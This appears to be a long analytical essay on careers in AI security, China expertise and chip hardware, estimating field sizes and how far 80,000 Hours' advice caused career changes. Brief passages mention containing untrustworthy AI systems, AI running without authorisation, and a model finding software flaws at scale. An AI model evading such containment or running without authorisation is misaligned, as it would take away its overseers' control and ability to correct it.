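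Todd thinks this argument is less convincing for young people. A new student may not even graduate before the fast scenario is over. Someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate, so a young person may do more good by betting on the middle scenario and accepting the risk of being too late.

At the lower invented rate of 10% a year, a person who needs ten years has a 35% chance of arriving in time, so the wait is justified if it makes them three times as useful. At 30% a year, the chance is below 3%, and they would have to be about 35 times as useful. Todd's lower figure of 10 times would easily justify the wait at 10% a year but falls far short at 30%, so anyone who expects fast progress needs unusually good reasons to think they will reach a very senior post.

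Todd's compromise is to plan for a timeline somewhat longer than the shortest one. He thinks younger people should focus on the middle scenario, while established people can focus on the fast one because they have less career capital left to gain. His 2026 book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, treats both preparing for too long and acting too early as mistakes, according to the host of the podcast SuperDataScience, who interviewed him.

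Long preparation has worked before. 80,000 Hours encouraged people to work on AI in about 2016, and Todd says those who did are now often senior in nonprofits, safety research teams or governments. He doesn't say how many followed the advice without success. A ten-year plan was also much less risky then than it is now.

### From beginners to experienced staff

The security advice has changed in line with the arithmetic. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it more likely than not that dozens of suitable jobs would exist in ten years. They suggested training on a top industry team or at an intelligence agency, such as the NSA in the United States or GCHQ in Britain. They thought the path was most promising for people with a technical background who could learn security fairly quickly. One reader commented that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer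 at Google.

This was reasonable advice at the time. Someone who started in 2019 and needed five years would have been ready in 2024, when AI companies were expanding their security teams. Someone starting the same five years now would not be ready until the end of 2031, after most of the dates in Lifland and colleagues' forecast and in Todd's fast scenario.

The 2026 review is mainly for experienced security staff, who can learn about AI on the job or from courses that may last only a week. 80,000 Hours thinks AI specialists don't have the time to learn to think like an attacker. It also says the field has far more junior than senior people, so experienced staff are also useful as managers.

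80,000 Hours still has advice for beginners, but it favours quick routes. It suggests joining a research fellowship, working with a leading academic group, or becoming an expert in one narrow area, such as a particular way of verifying hardware. These plans make sense whether AI advances quickly or slowly, because a narrow skill can be useful within a year or two and a beginner can add to it if progress is slow. But a person with one narrow skill is more exposed if AI becomes able to do that work.

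80,000 Hours already preferred experienced people for hardware work in 2023. It suggested that experts could help by advising policy researchers without leaving their jobs, which requires almost no preparation. The broad China guide has changed least. The path it describes is still open to people who start with little more than an interest in the country, although that route is among the slowest.

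### Will AI do the specialists' work?

Someone who finishes training in time may still find that AI has taken over part of the job, and this is clearest in security. While Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model, it worked with a few partners to scan critical infrastructure and repair the flaws the model found. Anthropic later released a public version, but the US government forced the company to disable it within days, citing national security. 80,000 Hours notes that people dispute how dangerous that version was, and that AI may not help attackers more than defenders. Either way, a beginner who plans to spend years learning to find ordinary flaws by hand is preparing for work that AI can already do.

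Finding security flaws suits AI because a computer can often check whether an attack on a test system works. Work that depends on judgement has been harder to automate. Newsroom America describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding which of a company's systems an attacker would target first, or whether managers are ignoring a serious risk, is probably more like these tasks than like finding a flaw.

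AI is taking over the reading of formal documents, which is the part of Chinese that takes longest to learn. Conversation is quicker to learn and keeps more of its value. 80,000 Hours expected spoken Chinese to remain worth learning despite rapid improvements in translation apps, because it helps people make friends and shows their interest in the country. A few specialists should still learn to read formal Chinese well so that they can catch mistranslations, such as "safety" where the original means "security". Most beginners would do better to learn only conversation and spend the years this saves on AI policy.

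AI should be able to automate part of chip design too, because engineers test much of a design in simulation before anyone manufactures it. But the hardware experts that 80,000 Hours wants mostly do research or advise on policy, and need to know what chips and factories can do. AI can help them with calculations, but it can't as easily replace the physical work of building a tamper-proof device and having skilled attackers try to open it.

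### Why demand may rise before it falls

Automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. If AI instantly does half of a specialist's work, the specialist can get through twice as much, and if it does 90%, ten times as much. The employer stops needing the specialist only when AI does all of the work. Todd gives the example of radiologists, who spend about a third of their time analysing images. AI has become very good at this, but employment of radiologists in the United States has risen.

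Whether employers hire more people also depends on how much more of the work they want. Todd points out that most people need their accounts done only once a year, so if accounting gets cheaper, they mainly spend less on it. Security is different because AI produces more code to protect and gives attackers better tools. Software engineers who use AI agents already report being busier because they have to review everything the agents write.

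This is good news for people who already have the skills, but it may not last long enough to help beginners. Cash machines halved the number of tellers needed to run a bank branch, but banks opened so many new branches that the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. With AI, any such rise may be much shorter. In Todd's illustration, AI does 0.5% of a job in the first year and improves eightfold annually, so it does 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and practically everything in the fourth. A person who began a five-year training course in the first year would finish after the boom had ended.

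Trust is harder to automate than skill. Governments give security clearances to particular people, and 80,000 Hours lists the ability to get one as helpful in AI security. A Chinese scientist may speak frankly to a foreign colleague because they have known each other for years. Part of the job in security is also to contain AI systems that may be untrustworthy, so handing all of it to AI would defeat the purpose. But people earn this kind of trust slowly, so it mainly protects those who already have it from automation.

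The best argument for starting long training now is that governments might slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Either would make the decisive period last longer, and an agreement would also create work for people who can inspect chips, protect secrets during inspections and negotiate with Chinese officials. A beginner who spends five years learning hardware verification is therefore most likely to finish in time if AI is slowed down, which is also when the skill would be most useful. So the odds in the table are somewhat too pessimistic for this kind of work, though not for finding software flaws or translating documents.

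## How many people work in these fields

The case for all three careers relies on neglectedness, so the size of these fields matters. A recent estimate for one part of information security puts the same group at about 120 people or at 40 to 60 full-time workers. A reader who uses the wrong number could misjudge the value of joining by a factor of two or three.

Most published figures are guesses or personal tallies, and few count the same thing. Most also come from people who wanted more recruits.

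### Posts, trainees, employees and full-time equivalents

Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- posts that employers want filled
- people training for such posts
- people employed in the field
- full-time equivalents (FTE) focused on catastrophic risk, where two half-time workers count as one

Suppose a think tank has eight employees who each spend a quarter of their time on AI chips, four fellows who spend three months learning about chips, and two vacancies. Over a year, the employees provide two full-time equivalents (FTE) of work on chips and the fellows provide one, for a total of 3 FTE. The vacancies add nothing until they are filled. If half of the work concerns trade and is unrelated to catastrophes, the total relevant to catastrophes is 1.5 FTE.

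The number of full-time equivalent (FTE) workers is the best measure of how neglected a field is, because it reflects how much work gets done. For estimating someone's chances of getting a job, comparing the number of vacancies with the number of people training is more useful.

The same person can also appear in several counts. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* (2025) is a four-month, mostly remote programme for experienced cybersecurity professionals, many of whom presumably still work in cybersecurity while they train in AI security. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026) lists Calvin Duff, who spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese. Duff had just completed a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studying how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI, so adding up fellowship places would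 count Duff twice.

### Security: posts in 2019, contributors in 2026

Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed in 2019 that organisations working on catastrophic risks probably wanted about 3 to 15 people with substantial security expertise, mostly for work on AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 people within ten years. They also thought it at least "plausible" that demand would exceed 75, but only if projects to build very advanced AI grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

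These are numbers of posts, presumably including vacant ones such as the one Open Philanthropy had been trying to fill since 2018, so well under 15 people may have been doing the work. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave no method and said they were unsure.

The later estimate comes from Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. Chaver published it between November 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, and the middle of February 2026. Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem and guessed how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. The shortlist has five entries, but the estimates treat theft and tampering separately:

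| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights and algorithms | 30–40 |
| Tampering with models | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use dangerous abilities | 2–10 |
| Verifying how others use computing power | 20–30 |
| Using the work of untrusted AI systems safely | 5–15 |
| AI systems running without authorisation | 1–5 |

The ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, with a midpoint of 119, which matches Chaver's overall estimate of about 120. Chaver estimated that these people do the work of "something like" 40 to 60 full-time employees, so the average contributor spends between a third and a half of a full-time job on these problems.

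The method can undercount or overcount. Chaver probably missed independent researchers and unpublished work, which may be a serious gap in a field where companies and governments keep their defences secret. Someone who works on both theft and tampering may appear in two rows. The total also covers everyone who has worked on the problems, so it may include people who have since left.

It would also be a mistake to read 120 as the size of AI security as a whole. Chaver chose the shortlist partly because few people were working on those problems, so the small total is to some extent a result of the selection. Chaver's estimates for four areas that did not make the list are much larger:

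- 150–200 people on securing critical infrastructure
- 120–150 on securing code written by AI
- 150–200 on proving where digital content comes from
- 70–80 on testing how well AI can hack

Adding these would raise the total from about 120 to almost 700.

Chaver's figure of 120 can't be compared with the 2019 figure of 3 to 15 to measure the field's growth, because the 2019 figure counts posts and Chaver's counts people. The 2019 figure also covers biosecurity, which Chaver leaves out, and includes only jobs that need a security expert, whereas Chaver includes anyone who contributed, such as policy researchers. The comparison would suggest that the field has grown between 8 and 40 times, or between 3 and 20 times using Chaver's FTE figure, but neither range is meaningful.

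The 2019 forecast is easier to judge, because it only requires demand to pass a threshold. If two-thirds of Chaver's 40 to 60 FTE need real security expertise, that is more than 25 full-time jobs, before adding biosecurity, vacancies or work that Chaver missed. Anthropic's security team already had a few dozen people by early 2024, although many of them presumably do work that any large company needs. The lower forecast has therefore probably come true well before 2029. Whether demand has passed 75 depends on how many of the AI companies' ordinary security staff you count.

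### China: targets, then a ceiling

The figures in the 2018 guide to China careers are targets. 80,000 Hours wanted the effective altruism community to have, within a few years, at least 10 people who met its three-year standard for good knowledge of China. Its example was four people on AI, two on biological risks, two on foreign relations and one in another area. These add up to nine, so the target was evidently a round number. Elsewhere, the guide gives the figure as "up to 10–20" people.

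80,000 Hours thought it reasonable for 30 or more people to try the path seriously to get 10 specialists, which implies that about one in three would become a specialist. It also suggested building a network of over 100 people within two years. Its guide doesn't define membership of this network, so joining could require very little. According to the guide, a group on the Chinese messaging app WeChat for Chinese speakers interested in effective altruism had around 100 members.

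The guide gives no number beyond "several people" already on the path. The later review of AI work related to China notes an increase in people exploring the area since 2018, but gives no figure for it. Neither text shows whether the community ever reached its 10 specialists.

For the later review, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and were actively trying to improve coordination between China and the West. It based this on guesses that fewer than 1,000 people worked full-time on AI governance and that less than 10% of them were actively trying to improve this coordination.

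That calculation gives only an upper limit. The guesses are equally consistent with a field of 900 people, 9% of whom worked on China, and a field of 500, 3% of whom did, which would give totals of 81 and 15. Yet the review concludes that "only around 100 people" did this work as of 2021, treating the upper limit as the best estimate. A field of 15 would be far more neglected than a field of 100, so this error makes the career look less valuable than it could be given the guesses.

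The upper estimate is also uncertain. Neither guess comes from a count, and the calculation starts from people in governance, although the review also recommends technical safety research in Chinese companies and universities. A scientist in Shanghai who publishes with Western colleagues may do a lot for coordination without being included in the total. According to the review, the Chinese think tanks and university departments it lists have thousands of members. Most presumably work on other subjects, but a slightly broader definition of AI governance could add hundreds of people.

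The review still gives the 2021 figure, although 80,000 Hours updated other parts of the text in February 2026. This figure is not comparable with the 2018 targets because they count different groups of people. A Tsinghua University professor who had never heard of effective altruism would count only towards the 2021 figure, while an effective altruist who had spent three years studying Chinese factory farms would count only towards the 2018 targets.

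### Hardware: one author's tally

The hardware figures are the narrowest and probably the most careful. In the 2023 review, 80,000 Hours estimated that 3 to 12 FTE focused on existential risk were forecasting AI progress with an emphasis on hardware, and another 10 to 20 were working on other compute governance projects, for a total of 13 to 32.

Erich Grunewald, who wrote the review, asked some people, added up those he knew of and then raised the upper end of each range to allow for error. He left out support staff, such as a research group's office staff. Someone working in a field of about 30 people may know most of the others, so this method works better for hardware than it would for security. It misses people outside Grunewald's circle, especially in government and industry. Because he adjusted only the upper end, the lower figure doesn't allow for people he counted by mistake.

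No newer tally uses the same definition, but there are signs of growth. Chaver's 20 to 30 contributors on verifying computing power work on a problem that is as much about hardware as security. If they spend the same share of their time on it as Chaver's other contributors, they amount to about 7 to 15 FTE. That is close to the 2023 estimate for all of compute governance except forecasting, even though it excludes export controls. Some of these people will also have been in Grunewald's tally, so adding his figures to Chaver's would count them twice.

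The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also expanded its work on chips. It advertised for researchers and senior researchers (IAPS, *Researchers / Senior Researchers*), and by 2026 its compute policy team had a director and an associate director (IAPS, *Compute Policy*). With two layers of management, the team probably has more than a handful of members.

Counting names on a think tank's website would still be a poor way to measure its staff. The experts IAPS featured on the same page in 2025 included a consultant and someone listed under a different institute. Which of these jobs focus on catastrophic risk is also hard to tell. According to the advertisement, the team concentrates on strengthening the strategic advantage of the United States and its allies in AI and chips. Different people might count a new researcher there as one full-time worker on catastrophic risk, half of one,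 or none.

### What counts of the whole AI safety field add

Broader counts give little information about the three specialisms. In September 2025, organisations working on AI safety employed about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. This total comes from 115 entries found through web searches and an AI research tool, with staff numbers estimated from the organisations' websites. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on risks from advanced AI at a few thousand. This higher figure is plausible because many of them work at universities and companies that don't call themselves safety organisations.

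The entries for GovAI (40 FTE), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20) and Concordia AI (8) cover all their work on AI, with no separate figure for China or chips. RAND and IAPS are missing, although both are important employers for people interested in security and hardware. Only five organisations are listed under AI security, with 21 FTE between them. That is about half of Chaver's lower figure, partly because the category excludes security teams inside AI companies and policy institutes.

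Individual entries can be far off. Someone who worked at one research centre listed at 10 FTE estimated that it had about 18. At another, listed at 25, perhaps a quarter of the staff worked on questions relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. One organisation appears twice, with 10 FTE in one entry and 40 in the other. Many Chinese groups are also missing, so the total is especially unhelpful for judging the size of the China field.

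An earlier count by the same method put the whole field at about 400 FTE in 2022, of which only 100 were outside technical research. The apparent fivefold growth in governance and policy is overstated. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 500 FTE in the newer count. Some of them have hired since, but the newer count also includes broad institutes that the older one may have left out.

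Research papers are better documented than jobs. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers accepted each year at large AI conferences rose more than a hundredfold, and their share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. But paper counts are a particularly poor guide to how many people work in these three careers, because one person can write five papers in a year, and a security engineer or an organiser of unofficial talks may never write any.

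### Fellowships and conferences

GovAI reported that a record 74 people took part in its full-time, three-month fellowships in 2025, which adds up to 18.5 years of full-time work. The fellows studied a wide range of AI governance questions, and the total doesn't show how many intended to specialise in chips or China. But if one in ten went on to a job in compute governance, the field would gain about seven people from a single year's fellows, compared with the 13 to 32 FTE it had in 2023.

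Conferences give a rough idea of the size of the security field. The first was a half-day meeting in Las Vegas, announced in the AI Security Forum's *X-InfoSec Forum '23* (2023). The organisers invited people who already worked on security for existential risk, security professionals who wanted to move into it, and software engineers who might do so within two years.

The meeting became a full day the following year. The organisers announced the AI Security Forum (2024) as an event for about 180 people and the AI Security Forum (2025) as one for about 200, but actual attendance may have differed. FAR.AI's *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025) puts attendance at a sister event in February 2025 at around 200.

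An increase from 180 to 200 would be growth of 11% in a year, but places were limited and the organisers chose whom to invite, so attendance may reflect the size of the venue more than the size of the field. The events also can't be added together to get 580 people, because many of the same people probably attended more than one. *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* (2024) says the organisers were inviting a group similar to the previous year's, and three of the six keynote speakers announced for 2024 spoke again in Las Vegas in 2025.

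The guests also came from a much wider field than the one Chaver tried to count. Speakers in 2025 included staff from Cisco, Oracle and the US military research agency DARPA. The DC AI Security Forum (2026), an invitation-only event, lists the NSA and the security company CrowdStrike among past participants' employers. Some of these people may spend a few hours a year on catastrophic risk. A conference of 200 is therefore consistent with 120 contributors and 40 to 60 FTE, but it doesn't confirm either figure.

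### Can growth be inferred?

| Field | Figure | What it measures | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3–15 | Posts wanted | 2019 | Guess by Zabel and Muehlhauser |
| Security | Over 25 likely, over 75 plausible | Posts wanted by 2029 | 2019 | Forecast by the same people |
| Security | About 120 | Contributors to shortlisted problems | Winter 2025–26 | Guesses for each organisation by Chaver |
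| Security | 40–60 | FTE on the same problems | Winter 2025–26 | Rough estimate by Chaver |
| China | 10 specialists, 30 or more trying, network of over 100 | Targets for effective altruism | 2018 | Judgement by 80,000 Hours |
| China | Fewer than 100 | Full-time workers on AI coordination | 2021 | Two guesses multiplied by 80,000 Hours |
| Hardware | 3–12 | FTE on forecasting | Mid-2023 | Personal tally for 80,000 Hours |
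| Hardware | 10–20 | FTE on other compute governance | Mid-2023 | Same tally |

No two rows measure the same thing at different dates, so we can't calculate a growth rate for any of the three fields from the table. Other evidence makes it very likely that security is growing. Anthropic's security team has grown rapidly, but that is weak evidence about the rest of the field because the whole company was expanding quickly.

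Hardware has probably grown too, since think tanks have hired and governments have taken up several of their proposals. Technical AI safety as a whole has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. If hardware had grown at that rate since mid-2023, its 13 to 32 FTE would now be about 25 to 60. It might easily have grown faster, because chips have become much more important in American policy, but nobody has published a new count.

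The evidence is weakest for China. New institutions have appeared, including an association of Chinese AI safety groups in 2024, and the two governments have begun official talks, so more people must be spending some of their time on the subject. It is less clear whether more people work on it full-time, because a professor who joins an association or attends a dialogue twice a year usually keeps the same job.

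These fields are small even by the highest estimates, which supports the claim that they are neglected. The estimates are much less useful for choosing between the three, because the ranges for China and hardware overlap almost completely, and including or excluding one category of work changes the estimate for security more than several years of hiring would. Repeating Grunewald's tally with the same exclusions would be an easy way to find out how fast at least one of the fields is growing.

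## How many people entered because of the advice

80,000 Hours can describe people whose careers it changed, and it estimates that there are about 2,000 of them across all the careers it recommends. Its recent totals don't show how many chose information security, China expertise or hardware. An exact count of the people working in these fields wouldn't show how many entered because of the advice either.

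### Before, after and otherwise

To say that advice caused a career change, you need to know what the person planned before, what they did afterwards and what they would have done without the advice. A survey can record the first two fairly easily, but the third is always a guess.

80,000 Hours describes the case of Cullen, a law student who had considered environmental law, prison law, and corporate law as a way to earn money to donate. In 2017 an adviser suggested AI policy and introduced Cullen to several people in the field. This led to an internship and then a job offer from GovAI. Cullen and 80,000 Hours both thought it quite unlikely that this would have happened without the advice.

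The advice can also make a much smaller difference to someone's path. 80,000 Hours describes Caleb, a government adviser in New Zealand who took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University after getting its advice. He estimated a less than 50% chance that he would have been on this path anyway. But he already wanted to reduce existential risk, and without the advice he would probably have taken a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or stayed in government there.

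Advice may also just make a career change happen sooner. Michael Page, a former lawyer who became a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that 80,000 Hours led him to start working directly on important problems two years sooner than he otherwise would have.

Suppose 20 security engineers say that an article led them to work on AI, but ten would have moved at the same time anyway, six would have moved two years later, and four never would have. The article then added four careers and 12 years of work, much less than 20 careers.

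### How 80,000 Hours rates career changes

80,000 Hours records a plan change when someone reports that its advice shifted their career plans and that they expect to do more good as a result. In its 2018 review, it rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Staff based the rating on their judgment of how much more good the person would do and how likely it was that the change would have happened anyway.

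| Rating | Typical change | Recorded from 2013 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pledge to donate, or a switch to a more useful degree | 1,986 |
| 10 | About a 10% chance of reaching a post rated 100, or weaker evidence that the advice mattered | 133 |
| 100 | A promising post in a priority path, in significant part because of the charity | 20 |
| 1,000 | A change about ten times as valuable as one rated 100 | 1 |

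Someone whose rating later rose from 1 to 10 appears in both rows, so the table overstates the number of people. The charity also recorded five cases in which it thought it had made someone's career worse.

The 21 changes with the highest ratings account for about half of the roughly 6,000 points that the charity recorded in those years, or about 70% with the weights that staff considered more accurate. Most of the measured impact therefore depends on judgements about a very small group. If the 21 were spread evenly across the ten priority paths of 2018, each path would have about two.

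The totals also depended on how actively the charity sought survey responses. In 2018 it removed several prominent requests to fill in its impact survey, and the number of responses fell from 6,680 to 3,909. It recorded 487 changes rated 1, down from 632 the year before, but this doesn't necessarily mean the advice had become less influential.

80,000 Hours later added a simpler measure, the "criteria-based" plan change. This requires a new job or graduate course and at least a 30% chance that the person wouldn't have taken it without the charity. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, but 266 met these criteria. Staff considered 19 of the cases among the most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive.

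In 2023, 80,000 Hours told potential donors that it had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022. The table shows far more, presumably because the newer total leaves out small changes. 80,000 Hours guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000, since it hears about only a fraction of them. If 5% of these people had gone into one of the three specialisms (an invented share), that would be 30 of the tracked cases and about 100 in all, though some of them would have entered anyway.

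### Do the figures separate the three paths?

80,000 Hours has sometimes sorted plan changes by field. According to its *Annual review December 2017*, more than 15 people were in graduate school preparing for technical AI safety research because of the charity. The review also describes people who had moved into AI policy and biological risks. Information security, China expertise and hardware were not yet on the charity's list of recommended careers.

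In that review, staff estimated that 40% of the people with the year's larger plan changes had started to have an impact. Another 30% had taken a real step, such as entering graduate school, and the remaining 30% had changed their plans but not yet taken such a step. The gap between changing plans and starting work would be especially long in fields that require years of studying Chinese or computer engineering.

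The appendix to the 2018 review charts the top plan changes by priority path, but it came too early to test the advice on China. The China guide was less than a year old, and people had typically taken about two years from first using the website to reporting a change rated 10, so most China specialists in such a chart would have started their move before the guide existed. Security and hardware weren't priority paths. In the appendix, 80,000 Hours says it had noticed many more people talking about operations careers, which it had promoted that year, but it doesn't say the same of China.

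80,000 Hours' review summaries for 2020 and 2021–2022 give no figures for individual career paths. 80,000 Hours (2021) reported a net increase of 11 "top plan changes" in 2020, along with 188 changes that met its criteria. If each of those 188 people had only the minimum 30% chance of needing the charity's help, it would have caused about 56 of the changes. 80,000 Hours (2023) mostly reported use of its services, including a threefold rise in advising calls between 2020 and 2022.

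The review of 2023 to mid-2025 doesn't divide its results between the three paths either. It reports 491 searches for candidates on behalf of employers and 24 known placements in which the search made some difference. That is about one placement for every 20 searches, but the rate will probably rise because the charity did 100 of the searches in the last three months and hiring takes time.

80,000 Hours says that 15 roles it helped fill in 2025 would probably have stayed empty without its search. Its evidence is that, in each case, the employer wasn't considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route. This shows that the search changed whom the employer hired, but the employer might still have found someone else. The new hire may also have already worked in the field, in which case they changed jobs rather than entering it.

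The charity also knows of 142 people who found opportunities through its job board in 2024, including jobs, grants and volunteer projects. It thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, or about 430. A table in the review sorts the job board's placements by employer, which doesn't show each person's specialism, since an AI company may hire both a security engineer and a lawyer.

80,000 Hours holds about 1,400 advising calls a year. Among the 267 people it advised between 2014 and 2016, it had recorded four changes rated 100, or 1.5%. As a rough estimate, the same rate among 1,400 people would produce 21 such changes a year across all careers. The real number could be quite different because the charity's selection of applicants has changed since then. If a tenth of the 21 went into each specialism, each would gain about two people a year.

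### What the surveys measure

In the 2024 EA Survey of people in the effective altruism community, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. When asked what had most influenced their ability to have a positive impact, 34% named 80,000 Hours, making it the second most common answer after personal connections.

These results are good evidence that 80,000 Hours influences the movement. But the questions don't cover careers in security, China or hardware, so a respondent who values the charity may work on AI chips or on animal welfare. The EA Survey also misses people who followed the advice without joining the movement. For example, a security engineer who changed employer after reading one career review may never have heard of the survey.

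The charity's own users gave it even more credit in 2022, when 61% of survey respondents named it as the effective altruism resource that had most influenced their careers. 80,000 Hours advertised the survey widely and contacted some people it had turned down for advice, so the sample wasn't made up only of satisfied users. But it also emailed everyone it had advised and people whose successes staff had shared in an internal chat channel called "#wins", so the 61% can't be taken to represent readers in general.

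### People who tried the paths

Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post clearly led one reader, who already worked at Google, to take a six-month security rotation there. The rotation alone doesn't show whether the person went on to protect AI systems or returned to their old job.

Another person heard that security was a promising way to do good and joined a large consulting company. After a year and five client projects, they concluded that most of the projects did nothing to improve security. In one kind of project, a consultant would ask whether the client had a certain program, learn that it didn't, and report that the system was highly insecure. They advised others to learn on their own and become hackers instead. A count of people who entered security because of the advice would include this person, even though they thought consulting was a poor way to help.

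Some of the people who enter security will leave. One of the replies came from a software developer who had built security products for about six years and never intended to work in the field again. The developer didn't say that advice from effective altruists had led them into it, so this isn't a failure of the advice.

The advice can also lead people to stay in their current careers. A security specialist who mentors people at effective altruism conferences had often told those in security and other IT careers that they needn't retrain as AI researchers, and many were relieved to hear it. Once the movement paid more attention to security, people began asking the mentor how to retrain for security instead. Someone who stays in security because of the advice has changed their plans but not their job, so a survey about new jobs wouldn't count them.

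A graduate student in a field close to quantum computing read 80,000 Hours' short 2020 suggestion about AI hardware and spent about 100 hours exploring it. The student planned to do an internship in AI hardware and apply for a science policy fellowship, with a job in quantum computing as the fallback. A researcher who worked on hardware forecasts replied that they would benefit from talking to more hardware experts who cared about the long-term future. The suggestion had led to a serious investigation, but the student was already training in a related field and hadn't yet chosen a career.

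Brian Tse of Concordia AI has the most visible career in China work, but he helped write the 2018 guide, so he can't be counted as someone who entered because of it. To support the path, 80,000 Hours was also listing some jobs in China on its job board by 2020, although it had little capacity to cover other non-English-speaking countries. The listings made the advice easier to follow, but they aren't evidence that any readers got those jobs.

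Most of these accounts come from the early stages of a career, when people are most likely to write about their plans. Zabel and Muehlhauser's post linked to a form that 80,000 Hours managed for people interested in security careers. Contacting everyone who filled it in, including those who gave up, would reveal more than additional success stories.

### Who gets the credit?

Suppose a conference talk interests an engineer in AI security, and a call with 80,000 Hours then gives the engineer the confidence to apply for a job. If both were necessary, the conference organiser and 80,000 Hours can each truthfully say that the career move wouldn't have happened without them, and adding up their claims would count one engineer twice. If either would have been enough alone, neither can say this, although together they caused the move. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this problem in 2018 and said it hadn't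 found a better system.

Such overlaps are common. In the 2022 user survey, 59% of respondents said that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups and runs conferences, had also influenced their career plans. In its review of 2020, CEA listed a technical researcher as one of three strong cases of its impact. The researcher had gone on a retreat with a local group, then attended technical workshops and received coaching from 80,000 Hours.

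It is also hard to tell which part of 80,000 Hours' advice mattered. Of 39 people with a change rated 10 in 2018, 21 said reading its research was the most important cause. Of 13 people with changes rated 100 in 2017 and 2018, only two said this, while nine named one-on-one advice or a conversation with someone in the community. Many people may therefore start a career change because of the written reviews of security, China and hardware, but need personal contact to succeed.

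One commenter asked 80,000 Hours what alternative the highest ratings were based on, because they seemed to compare a person's new career only with the old one. Even if the advice clearly caused someone to take a post, another good candidate might otherwise have filled it.

### Missing people and private records

People who did well have more reason to answer a careers charity's questions than people who failed. Someone who spent two years learning Chinese, found no suitable job and lost interest may not see the survey. In 2018, 80,000 Hours added a question about ways it had made people's careers worse, and said it had probably missed some cases of this.

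Respondents may also exaggerate the charity's role, especially when its staff interview them. Someone who used to evaluate the charity's impact listed this among the weaknesses of its most detailed measure. That measure also took hundreds of hours to compile, and staff often disagreed about how to rate a case.

Other errors make the advice look less effective than it is. Many people never report a change, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the change comes one to four years after the main year in which someone uses its services. Someone who relied on the 2023 security review might not have changed jobs until 2027.

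The charity says it can't publish much of its evidence because of the personal details in it. In a small field, colleagues could easily recognise a chip engineer who moved to a Washington think tank in a particular year. But reporting that, say, eight people had entered security would identify nobody, so privacy is a better reason for withholding case studies than for leaving out totals by path.

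### Would they have come anyway?

80,000 Hours made security a priority path in 2023, while AI companies were expanding their security teams. It published its hardware review in the year after the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. News coverage and new vacancies would have drawn some people into both fields without any advice, so comparing the number of entrants before and after each review would overstate the charity's influence.

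It would be more informative to compare applicants interested in security whom the charity only just accepted for a call with those it only just turned down. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls. If 12% of the accepted group and 8% of the rejected group later worked in AI security, the calls would have brought in about four extra people per 100 accepted. This wouldn't measure the effect of the written reviews, since both groups would probably have read them.

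Rising demand makes it more likely that people would have entered these fields anyway, but the advice may have brought them in sooner. Starting two years earlier adds only 5% to a 40-year career, but it could account for a large part of a specialist's contribution if AI companies and governments make the most important decisions within the next five years.
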